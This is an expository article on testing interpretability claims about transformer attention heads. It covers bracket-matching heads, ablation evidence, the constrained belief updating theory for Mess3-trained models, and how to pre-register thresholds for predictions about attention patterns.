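# Testing whether attention patterns in a trained model match the structure a theory predicts

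## Attention patterns and the kinds of claim made about them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Most large language models are transformers. Units called attention heads move information from one token to another. For each text, a head produces a table of weights, called its attention pattern, that shows how strongly each position draws on each of the others. Theories of transformers often predict this pattern. One theory may predict that a head puts its weight on the previous token, another that it puts its weight on an unmatched bracket, and another that the weight decays with distance at a set rate. Testing such a theory on a trained model means finding out whether the prediction holds and, if it does, how much of the theory the result supports.

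Anyone with access to a model's weights can print its attention patterns, and early researchers read them as an explanation of what the model was doing. In 2019, for instance, Clark and colleagues found heads that link verbs to their direct objects and pronouns to the people they refer to. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the shift since then to the view that attention maps can suggest plausible hypotheses, but a causal claim needs an intervention on the model.

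### What an attention head computes

The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at every position. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

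Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, leaving aside a normalisation step. A head has four learned weight matrices. Three of them turn each $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head then compares the query at the destination $i$ with the key at each source $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. Without the division, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the products grow with $d_k$ and push the next step into a range where training barely moves the weights. That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights:

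$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

The second half of the formula is the causal mask. A language model learns to predict the next token, so no position may draw on tokens that come after it. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. With it the head averages the values, applies its fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination:

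$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + h_i$$

The other heads in the layer do the same in parallel, each adding its own $h_i$.

Two matrix products determine what an attention head does. $W_Q^T W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how it writes that to its output. They justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

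A small example, with invented numbers, shows the steps. The text so far is `( [ ] x`, and the next token should close the bracket that is still open. That bracket is the `(` at position 1, because `]` has already closed the `[`. Let the query at `x` be $(2,0,1,1)$ and the four keys, in order, $(2,0,1,1)$, $(1,1,0,0)$, $(0,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The dot products are 6, 2, 0 and 2. Since $d_k = 4$, dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 3, 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1.00 and 2.72, which sum to 26.52 after rounding, so the weights are 0.76, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10. With similarly invented scores for the other rows, the whole pattern is:

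| Destination | `(` | `[` | `]` | `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `]` | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| `x` | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Suppose `(` has the value $(1,0)$, `[` has $(0,1)$, and the other two tokens have $(0,0)$. The weighted sum at `x` is then $(0.76, 0.10)$. If $W_O$ maps the first component to a direction that raises the score of `)` and the second to one that raises the score of `]`, the head pushes the model towards the right answer. Reversing the sign of $W_O$ leaves the table above unchanged, but the head then pushes the model away from the right answer.

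### What the architecture fixes before training

Some features of every attention pattern follow from the formulas alone. No attention weight is negative, each row sums to one, and everything above the diagonal is zero. The first row is a 1 followed by zeros, because the first token can attend only to itself. A head with random parameters has all of these properties, so a theory that predicts only "a probability distribution over the past" doesn't predict anything about the effect of training.

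Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens, so that row $i$ contains the weight $1/i$ in each visible cell. Averaged over the four rows of a four-token text, the first token receives 0.52 and the last 0.06. These averages would fit a theory that early tokens attract more attention, even though the head weights all visible tokens equally. Likewise, when the weight on one token rises, the total weight on the others has to fall because each row sums to 1, so the fall is not evidence that the tokens compete.

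Under the principle of falsification, a result tests a claim only if some other possible result would have counted against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that, in parts of the interpretability literature, attention heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without giving them anything they could refute. One remedy is to set a numerical threshold before looking at the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses such a threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly weaken it afterwards.

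### Four claims about one head

Suppose a researcher calls some head a bracket-matching head. The label could stand for any of these:

1. Shape: from most positions, the head puts most of its weight on a single earlier token.
2. Tracking: where the next token is a closing bracket, the heavily weighted token is the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.
3. Use: the model relies on the head to produce the right closing bracket.
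4. Algorithm: the model finds that bracket by the steps that a particular theory lays down.

The list runs from the easiest claim to support to the hardest. Researchers have no shared standard for deciding when evidence justifies a stronger claim. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about what attention heads do, notes that the usual combination of evidence has no agreed validation protocol.

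The shape claim fails if the rows are flat or split their weight among several positions. The claim is substantive because the architecture doesn't force rows to be sharp. It doesn't involve brackets, though, so a head that always attends to the previous token satisfies it.

For the tracking claim the choice of text matters a great deal. In `( x` the unmatched opener is also the nearest opener and the first token, so a head with its weight there could be following any of three rules. In `( [ ] x` the nearest opener is `[`, and a head that puts its weight on `[` is not matching brackets. (The first token is still the right answer, so ruling out that rule takes yet another text, such as `x ( [ ] x`.)

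Real heads satisfy the tracking claim to varying degrees. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied a 25-million-parameter transformer trained on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings, with parentheses around side branches and paired digits where a ring closes. They define a head's pointer mass as the average attention weight from each closing token to its correct opening token. Their best head for parentheses has a pointer mass of 0.490. This would confirm the claim if the threshold were 0.4 but not if it were 0.5, so the result tests the claim only if the researcher chose the threshold before seeing it.

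In a general language model the match can be looser still. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined Pythia-1B, an openly released model with a billion parameters. One of the heads they identify as reading the required bracket type gives its largest weight to the matching opener in only 17.57% of cases, averaged over distances from 2 to 24 tokens. Yet the head does respond to content. Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opener with a key from the same position in another string, which had a different type of bracket there. Over 6,212 such swaps, the mean weight on that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Distance alone cannot explain the drop, because the position did not change. The swap does not show which content matters, because a key from another string may differ in more than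 the bracket's type.

### From pattern to use

The claim that a model uses a head is a claim about how the model's output changes when someone intervenes on that head. In an ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises a component, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures how the model's output changes. A large change means that the intact model depends on the component for that output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text and replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another text. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the inserted value carries information that the output depends on.

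The use claim fails if ablating the head leaves bracket prediction as good as before, or harms it no more than ablating some other head. Varadi and colleagues found that removing the head for parentheses lowered the share of generated strings that describe a possible molecule from nearly 100% to 63.7%, while removing one of ten randomly chosen heads left it at 90.3% on average. The attention pattern and the ablation result agree for parentheses, but not for ring digits. Removing the ring-digit head with the high pointer mass (0.307) still left 79.6% of strings valid, whereas removing a head in an earlier layer with a pointer mass of 0.033 lowered validity to 25.4%. Ranking the heads by their attention patterns would therefore have picked out the wrong one. The four claims also do not form a strict hierarchy, because a model can depend on a head for a job even though the head barely attends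 to the token that the job seems to be about.

A drop in overall quality is weak evidence for a specific function, since damage to almost any important part would cause one. Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, report a more selective result, also on SMILES. Their model has 206,000 parameters and applies the same block of weights eight times in succession. Removing one head during the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points but did not change ring or valence errors. Removing any other head had a much smaller effect. One of their controls is harder to interpret than they suggest. When they removed the entire first pass, including that head's contribution, bracket errors stayed at baseline. The model can evidently match brackets without what the head adds in that pass, and the damage comes from running the rest of the pass without it. The finding also depends on the model. In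 a version with 53,000 parameters, the head with the largest effect differed between training runs, and in one run no single head had much effect.

A head can also perform the claimed function on the examples tested but not on others. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) measured how much individual heads contribute to the correct number of closing parentheses in code. On lines that need two, two heads stood out, and both appeared to count. On lines that need three or four, one of them still promoted the correct number, but the other kept promoting two, which worked against the right answer.

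### From use to algorithm

An algorithm claim needs an algorithm, written out so that its intermediate steps can turn out to be absent. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) sets out one that Yao and colleagues devised by hand for a two-layer transformer:

1. A head in the first layer attends evenly to everything so far, with the value +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones. Its output is the bracket depth (openers minus closers) divided by the position.
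2. The first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that works on each position separately, converts this number into a distinct vector for each depth.
3. A head in the second layer uses these vectors as queries and keys, and attends to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth.

On `( [ ] x`, counting the letter as 0, the first head computes $(1+1-1+0)/4 = 1/4$ at position 4, which is the depth, 1, divided by the position, 4. At position 3 the depth is also 1 but the output is 1/3, so step 2 has to take position into account. The second head then attends to `(`, whose depth of 1 matches the depth at `x`, and not to `[`, which has depth 2.

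A head that finds the matching opening bracket by counting depth would show the same attention pattern if earlier layers instead removed each completed pair and the head attended to the latest opener left. Ablating the head would also do the same harm in both cases. Evidence against depth counting therefore has to come from erasing the depth information. If the head still finds the bracket, the model is not relying on depth counting. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found that erasing the directions that encode depth did little harm to small transformers trained on bracket strings, while blocking attention to the matching opener severely impaired performance. They also found signs that the same directions help to steer attention, so the result weakens the depth-counting account without quite refuting it.

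The evidence is less conclusive for models trained on ordinary text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues reported a head in a two-layer language model that mostly attends to the matching opening delimiter, such as a bracket or quotation mark. When they ablated it, 98% of the thousand predictions that suffered most involved closing a delimiter. They did not examine whether the head takes part in any of the algorithms known from theory, and said it was unclear whether transformers learn such algorithms in practice.

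Ji and colleagues have since gone further with Pythia-1B. They matched the steps of a stack algorithm, which keeps a running list of open brackets, to the components that seem to carry them out, and then fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of the residual stream to the contents of the stack. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the components that write to it cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses something like a stack. (The starting accuracy is low partly because a new opening bracket would also have been legal at most of these positions.) But when Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions. An exact stack would do so every time, so Pythia-1B at best approximates the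 algorithm.

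## Deriving a prediction from theory and fixing it in advance

Much of the work on bracket heads starts from a pattern that someone has already seen, but a theory can also come first. A researcher who knows exactly how the training data arose and what an attention head can compute may be able to work out the attention pattern on paper and then look for it in a trained model. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Their transformers have a single layer and their data comes from a random process with three hidden states, so a reader can follow the whole derivation. Some of its predictions were much easier to get right than others.

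### The process and its ideal predictor

The process, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among states that an observer cannot see and emits a visible token at each step. It has three states, 1, 2 and 3, and three corresponding tokens, `a`, `b` and `c`. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays put with probability $1-2x$. It then emits the token for the resulting state with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, it stays put 70% of the time and its token matches its state 60% of the time.

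The best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) explains that this predictor updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each token, then averages the states' next-token probabilities, weighted by the belief. Before any token, the belief is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Suppose the first token is `a`. State 1 is three times as likely to produce `a` as either other state, so the belief becomes (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The hidden state may then change, which makes the old evidence less reliable and moves the belief back toward equal probabilities, to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the second token is also `a`, multiplying by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescaling gives (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

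How far a token moves the belief depends on the current belief. The first `a` raises the probability of state 1 by 0.27. After a long run of `a`s, each new one raises it by only 0.22, from 0.60 to 0.82.

### Why a head can only add up corrections

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, and each update uses the result of the last. An attention head processes all positions at once, so it can't carry results from one position to the next. Whatever it takes from position $j$ passes through the value vector at $j$, which in the first layer depends only on the token at $j$ and its position, not on earlier tokens. Simplex (2025), the research group that developed the theory, therefore asks what a predictor's beliefs should be if it can only sum contributions from separate positions.

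The proposed answer is

$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \left[\Pr(S_i \mid z_j) - \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token is seen, $S_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and $z_j$ is the token at position $j$. For each visible position, the head adds the change that the token there would make to the belief if it were the only token seen. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating.

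For the text `aa`, the second token adds 0.27 to the probability of state 1, and the first adds 0.15 because one move has weakened its effect. This brings the probability to 0.75, close to the 0.73 from Bayes' rule. But each token's correction is calculated separately from the others, so the sum overshoots when many tokens agree. After a long run of `a`s it approaches 0.93, where Bayes' rule gives 0.82. In this theory, the attention layer produces the sums and the MLP after it converts them into the full Bayesian beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues do not work out how the MLP does this.

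The architecture doesn't force the additive form. Attention weights come from queries and keys, both of which can depend on the tokens, so a head could weigh an earlier `a` more heavily when the current token is also `a`. In the trained models, the weights were nearly the same regardless of the tokens. The theory takes this observation as an assumption rather than deriving it.

### From beliefs to attention weights

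The next step is to find how quickly a correction fades. The table of probabilities for moving between states has $1-2x$ on its diagonal and $x$ everywhere else, so it can be written as

$$T = (1-3x)\,I + x\,J$$

where $I$ leaves a list of numbers unchanged and $J$ replaces every entry with the sum of all the entries. A correction is the difference between two sets of probabilities. Its entries sum to zero, so the $J$ term vanishes, and each move of the process simply multiplies the correction by $1-3x$. This number is an eigenvalue of $T$, a factor by which the matrix stretches certain vectors without turning them. Call it $\lambda$, and let $b_j$ be the belief after seeing the token at $j$ alone. Then

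$$\Pr(S_i \mid z_j) - \pi = \lambda^{i-j}\,(b_j - \pi)$$

A head adds $A_{ij} u_j$ to the residual stream at $i$, where $u_j = W_O v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix has acted on it. Piotrowski and colleagues now make their central assumption, which they call an ansatz: some fixed linear map $f$ turns the residual stream after attention into the constrained belief. Matching the two sums position by position gives, for every earlier position $j < i$,

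$$A_{ij}\, f(u_j) = \lambda^{i-j}\,(b_j - \pi)$$

The vector $u_j$ belongs to the source and is the same for every destination. Any change as the destination moves on must therefore come from the attention weight:

$$A_{i+1,\,j} = \lambda\, A_{ij} \qquad \text{for } j < i$$

With $x = 0.15$, $\lambda$ is 0.55. If a position gives a weight of 0.30 to the token just before it, the next position should give that token 0.165, and the one after that 0.091. The theory has no adjustable parameter here, so $\lambda$ must be 0.85 at $x = 0.05$ and 0.25 at $x = 0.25$. At $x = 1/3$ it is zero, because each move then makes all three states equally likely and old tokens carry no useful information.

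The table below shows an attention pattern that satisfies the rule exactly for $\lambda = 0.55$. The weight on the token just before the destination is invented in each row (0.60 in the second row, 0.30 in the later ones), and the other weights follow from the rule and the requirement that each row sum to one.

| Destination | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
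| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.300 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.165 | 0.300 | 0.344 |

The weights decay down each column, starting below the diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the remaining weight in its row. The weights need not decay along the rows. In the last row, the first token has a slightly larger weight than the second, although it is further away. Someone who tested the theory along rows would count that as a failed prediction.

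The same equation also fixes the size of the value vectors:

$$f(u_j) = \frac{\lambda}{A_{j+1,\,j}}\,(b_j - \pi)$$

Value vectors for the same token must point the same way, and their length must vary inversely with the attention they receive from the next position. In the table, position 1 receives 0.60 from position 2, while later positions receive 0.30 from the position after them, so the value vector at position 1 should be half as long as that of the same token at a later position. Position 2 divides its attention between only two tokens, so the first token gets a large share, and its value vector must be shorter to keep it from counting twice as much.

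This prediction is riskier than the one about decay. If the head were only averaging the tokens, with more weight on recent ones, the value vectors would not have to change length in this way.

To test these predictions, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate model on about 15 million tokens for each pair of values of $\alpha$ and $x$. The models have a 64-dimensional residual stream, learned positional embeddings and one or two heads. The researchers ran each model on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens, so they could not have picked test text that favoured the theory. For $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, they report that the attention weights closely match the predicted decay. The value vectors form three bundles, one for each token. The weight from position 2 to position 1 is much larger than the other weights between neighbouring positions, and the first value vector is correspondingly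 shorter.

### When one head is not enough

The theory predicts that the correction alternates in sign when $x$ is above 1/3, because $\lambda$ is then negative. At the largest possible value, $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state from one step to the next. A token that points to state 1 is then evidence against that state one step later, weaker evidence for it two steps later, and so on, with the correction running 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125.

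A single head cannot produce this sequence. Its attention weights are never negative and $u_j$ is fixed, so a given token always pushes the belief in the same direction, whatever its distance from the destination. Two heads can produce it if their value vectors point in opposite directions. In the simplest arrangement, one head attends to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances, and the weights in each head are multiplied by $\lambda^2$ every two positions (0.25 when $x = 0.5$).

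Piotrowski and colleagues trained both versions. With one head and a negative $\lambda$, the model represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, as measured by KL divergence, which measures the gap between its probabilities and the ideal ones. At $x = 0.5$, the representation was visibly the wrong shape. With two heads, a single layer predicted well at every parameter setting they tried, and the two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

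This is the best evidence in the paper, because one head might well have been enough. An extra head also adds parameters, so the useful comparison is between how much it helps above $x = 1/3$ and how much it helps below. Piotrowski and colleagues plot the errors for several values of $x$ and find that the second head is necessary above 1/3.

The result is less informative about what each head does. Only the difference between the two heads' contributions has to equal the alternating sequence, and many pairs of patterns, including the even and odd split, have that same difference. So evidence that the combined output oscillates as predicted doesn't show that the heads use that split.

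### How much the fit supports

The lay summary of *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* contrasts the paper's approach with observing what transformers do after the fact. That contrast is overstated for the exponential decay. The paper reports that the researchers had already seen the weight $n$ tokens back come out at about $(1-3x)^n$, and that this agreement encouraged them to adopt the ansatz. Because they chose the ansatz partly for its fit to the decay, the decay can't count as a successful prediction in the ordinary way. The derivation still explains why the rate should depend on $x$. If the first observation covered only a few values of $x$, every further value was a genuine test, but the paper doesn't make clear how the observations and the derivation alternated.

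The lengths of the value vectors and the need for a second head are stronger evidence, because both follow from the ansatz and neither was part of the stated reason for adopting it. The evidence on lengths is still more limited than the formula suggests. The neighbour weights are all about the same except at the first position, so the data show only a difference between that position and the rest, not an inverse relationship over a range of values.

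The paper also shows the fit of the decay in a figure, but without a rival curve. Starting from 0.30, the theory gives weights of 0.165, 0.091 and 0.050 at the next three distances. A weight that falls as one over the distance gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.075, and the two curves are hard to tell apart by eye over the first steps. Reporting the error of each curve would show which fits better.

Another process suggests caution in treating attention decay as a signature of the theory. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again with two new random bits. Only combinations of bits are informative about the present hidden state, so the correction from any single earlier token is zero, and the theory predicts that the head will take nothing from the past. In a small hackathon project, a four-layer transformer trained on these sequences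 still learned to predict them fairly well, and attention decayed with distance in most heads of its last layer. These measurements are preliminary, and four layers can combine bits in ways that one layer cannot. But if the measurements are confirmed, trained heads can show roughly exponential decay for reasons unrelated to constrained belief updating as Piotrowski and colleagues define it.

The match between the predicted and actual representations is close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is that the additive sum stops resembling a belief when tokens are very informative. At $x = 0.15$, a long run of one token pushes the sum above 1 or below 0 when $\alpha$ is more than about 0.63 or less than about 0.18, which is close to where the match starts to worsen. This may be a coincidence,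 since activations can take values that no probability can. The settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, lie far outside the range where the match is close. Ten identical tokens would give a sum of about 3.1 at those settings, so a one-layer model trained at them would be a severe test of the theory.

One prediction fails outright. Since the head and the token's own embedding $e_j$ must together produce the correction for the current token, the theory requires

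$$f(e_j) = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda A_{jj}}{A_{j+1,\,j}}\right)(b_j - \pi)$$

The embeddings lie along the predicted line, but at the first two positions they point opposite to the prediction. Piotrowski and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. At position 1 the causal mask forces $A_{11} = 1$, so the bracket is positive only if $A_{21}$ exceeds $\lambda$. The formula is thus especially sensitive at the start of the sequence, where the softmax covers the fewest tokens. Two positions is a substantial exception in a sequence of ten, and a summary that compared only the later positions would hide it.

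The constrained belief is two-dimensional because its three probabilities sum to one. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the two largest directions account for 89% of the variation in the activations after attention. At $x = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, they account for 80%, and it takes five directions to reach 98%. The theory does not cover the remaining variation, some of which may record position.

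None of this makes the agreement accidental, though Simplex itself describes the fit to the activations as good but imperfect. The derivation applies to one layer with few heads, and the detailed correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads. Piotrowski and colleagues added models with several layers in the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In those models, the later layers refine the representations that the first layer builds.

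### A forecast published before the experiment

Publishing a prediction before anyone has the data removes doubt about which came first. Shai, one of the theory's developers, posted such a prediction for Simplex. The planned experiment runs two independent Mess3 processes side by side and trains a transformer on the pairs of tokens they produce. The prediction gives the number of heads and their decay rates for four pairs of eigenvalues. In the table, $n$ is the distance from source to destination, and the values of $x$ follow from $\lambda = 1-3x$.

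| Eigenvalues | Values of $x$ | Heads forecast | Attention forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 1 | $0.7^n$ |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.10 and 0.23 | 2 | $0.7^n$ in one head, $0.3^n$ in the other |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 0.10 and 0.43 | 3 | $0.7^n$ in one head, $0.3^n$ divided between two |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 0.10 and 0.57 | 2 | $0.7^n$, with one head shared by both processes and the other for odd distances |

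In the last row, the two processes need corrections of the same size at every distance, with the same sign at even distances and opposite signs at odd ones, so they can share heads. A vaguer theory, such as one in which each process gets its own head and each negative eigenvalue adds another, would predict three heads.

Mess3 cannot have an eigenvalue of −0.7. Its probability of staying in the same state is $1-2x$, so $x$ cannot exceed 0.5 and the eigenvalue cannot fall below −0.5. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5 would test the same idea.

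The forecast of three heads for 0.7 and −0.3 has another problem, since on the theory's own equations two are enough. Let $p$ and $q$ be the corrections that a token pair calls for in the first and second process. At distance $n$ the heads must together supply $0.7^n p + (-0.3)^n q$. Give one head the value vector $p + q$ and the other $p - q$, with weights

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.7^n + (-0.3)^n\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.7^n - (-0.3)^n\right]$$

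These weights are 0.20 and 0.50 at distance 1, 0.29 and 0.20 at distance 2, and never negative. The parts with $p$ add up to $0.7^n$ and the parts with $q$ to $(-0.3)^n$, as required. Halving these weights and doubling the value vectors leaves room in each row for the other weights. So if a trained model did the task with two heads, the forecast would be wrong, but constrained belief updating would not be refuted. Three heads would follow only with a further assumption, for instance that training tends to produce heads that each handle one process.

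Simplex does not appear to have published the outcome. The closest experiment is in *Transformers learn factored representations*, where Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on five processes at once, three of them Mess3, and gave each combination of outputs its own token. They predicted that a model would need 10 dimensions for its beliefs if it tracked the processes separately, and 242 if it tracked every combination of hidden states. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 predicted for a model that tracks every combination. This is a good test because the rival predictions were specific and far apart. But the main experiments examine the geometry of the representations and don't count heads or measure decay rates, so the forecast remains open.

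### Pass marks and what happens to them

A forecast of "two heads" is easy to score. A forecast that attention "will be $0.7^n$" is not, because no trained network will match it exactly, and someone has to decide how close is close enough. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, whose argument for fixed thresholds came up earlier, puts this into practice for a two-layer model with 104,000 parameters, trained on strings with three types of bracket. Its author, Jordan McCann, set four pass marks for a written account of how the model works:

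- the average KL divergence between the outputs of the account and those of the model must be below 0.0001;
- the largest mean squared difference between their weights must be below 0.001;
- predicted and measured effects of patching single components must correlate above 0.99;
- predicted and measured effects of ablating them must also correlate above 0.99.

The model's divergence was 0.000174, which is 1.74 times the first limit. McCann calls this a near miss and attributes most of it to the output that gives bracket depth. When McCann deliberately damaged the model by blurring its depth output, the divergence rose to 0.226, nearly a thousand times the intact model's value on the same test. This indicates that the limit can be used to detect a wrong account.

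The results met the other three thresholds perfectly, and McCann rightly calls those passes trivial. McCann had planned to write the account independently and compile it into weights, but the software was not available. McCann instead used the trained model itself with labels attached, which made the difference in weights zero by construction. The plan also named a gradient-based method for predicting the effects of patching. Across five training runs, the correlation between its predictions and the measurements ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and McCann replaced it with a method that mathematically must reproduce the measured effect, apart from rounding. McCann counts only a change in the training penalty as a departure from the plan, but these two changes were also departures. They did more damage because they kept the thresholds but made them impossible to fail.

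McCann's substantive tests applied the account of one training run to four others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, and the best weight differences were between 0.26 and 0.30, so the account clearly missed both kinds of mark. None of the four marks applies directly to attention patterns, which McCann left out, reasoning that they follow from the weights. That is reasonable for a complete account of a model, but a theory that predicts only an attention pattern needs a mark for that pattern.

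A forum report from 2026 gives a cleaner example of a failed prediction. Its author held that a transformer keeps a piece of information in its residual stream if, and only if, that information is needed to predict the next token. For a model that solves mazes, this implied that the residual stream would not contain the starting cell at late steps, since only the current cell and the goal matter then. The author committed the prediction to a public code repository before training. It said that a probe, a small network that tries to read the information out, would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

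The author then weakened the theory by adding that attention carries some input tokens forward whether or not the model needs them. Before testing the revised theory on new data, the author recorded two predictions, with their limits, for a model of web-server logs. The first was that the size of the first request would be present, and this held, with a gap of 0.17. The second was that a running count of large responses would be absent, but it was present, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after allowing for the possibility that the probe was only detecting position. This check was not in the plan, but it could only have helped the theory, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the second prediction failed.

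### What to fix before looking

A prediction about attention leaves several choices open, and each of them can turn a miss into a match after the fact.

The first choice to fix is which heads the claim covers. A one-layer model with one head leaves nothing to choose. But suppose a layer has eight heads whose attention decays at independent rates, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one rate falls within 0.05 of the predicted 0.55 is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. A researcher who checks all eight heads and reports the best match would therefore appear to confirm a worthless theory more often than not. The plan should name the head or give a rule for finding it that does not use the pattern under test, for example by choosing the head whose ablation harms performance most on separate data.

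The plan also has to specify the inputs and the positions within them that the prediction covers. In the Mess3 experiments, the first two positions behave differently from the rest. Leaving them out might be sensible, because the softmax has so few positions to distribute attention over, but the plan has to give that reason in advance. If the reason comes after the results, the exclusion removes the cases that count against the theory. The plan has to state the settings of the process too, because the current evidence favours only a claim about Mess3 with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, not one about Mess3 in general.

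The prediction also needs to specify the metric. "Attention decays by a factor of 0.55" could refer to columns or rows, and the table above satisfies the theory under one reading and violates it under the other. A better target would be the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, because the theory fixes that product rather than the weight alone. With two heads of opposite sign, the target would be the difference between their products.

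A threshold should be tight enough to rule out the nearest alternative. The theory predicts a ratio of 0.55 at $x = 0.15$ and 0.40 at $x = 0.20$. With a tolerance of 0.10, a measured ratio of 0.47 would confirm the theory at both settings, so a head that ignored $x$ and always produced that ratio would pass. The tolerance has to be below 0.075 so that no ratio fits both predictions.

Finally, the plan should state, before the result arrives, which result would count as failure and what it would refute. For the pair 0.7 and −0.3, a model that uses two heads would refute the forecast but not the equations behind it. The plan should also say when to exclude a run. A model that never learned to predict its training data can't be used to test a theory of how it predicts, but undertraining is also an easy excuse for a failed forecast. Setting a limit on the model's error beforehand prevents researchers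 from deciding that a model was undertrained only after they see the result.

To test the predicted decay in Mess3, a researcher could commit in advance to training five one-head models at each of $x = 0.05$, 0.15 and 0.25, with $\alpha = 0.4$, and discarding any whose divergence from the ideal predictor exceeds a stated limit. For each remaining model, the researcher would take the median of $A_{i+1,j}/A_{ij}$ on all sequences of ten tokens, over every source from position 3 onwards and every later destination. The medians should lie within 0.05 of 0.85, 0.55 and 0.25, respectively. If more than one model at any setting misses its target, the claim about decay has failed for that setting, whatever the value vectors look like.

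## Attention patterns found in most language models

Piotrowski and colleagues tested their Mess3 models on sequences of up to ten tokens. Language models process far longer sequences, and in many of them most heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. A theory in which attention decays smoothly with distance doesn't allow for this. Extending such a theory to language models requires knowing which other patterns occur in them, how often, and what produces them.

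Two shapes are easy to spot in a printed attention pattern. A vertical stripe is a column of high weights, which appears when nearly every later position attends to the same token. A diagonal stripe appears when every position attends to the token a fixed number of positions back.

In the first layer of GPT-2, an openly released language model from 2019, the weights themselves go a long way towards explaining both. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, start from the input at position $i$, which is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position embedding $p_i$. A normalisation step divides this sum by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its components. The score is then

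$$s_{ij}\sqrt{d_k} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^T M\,(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^T (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

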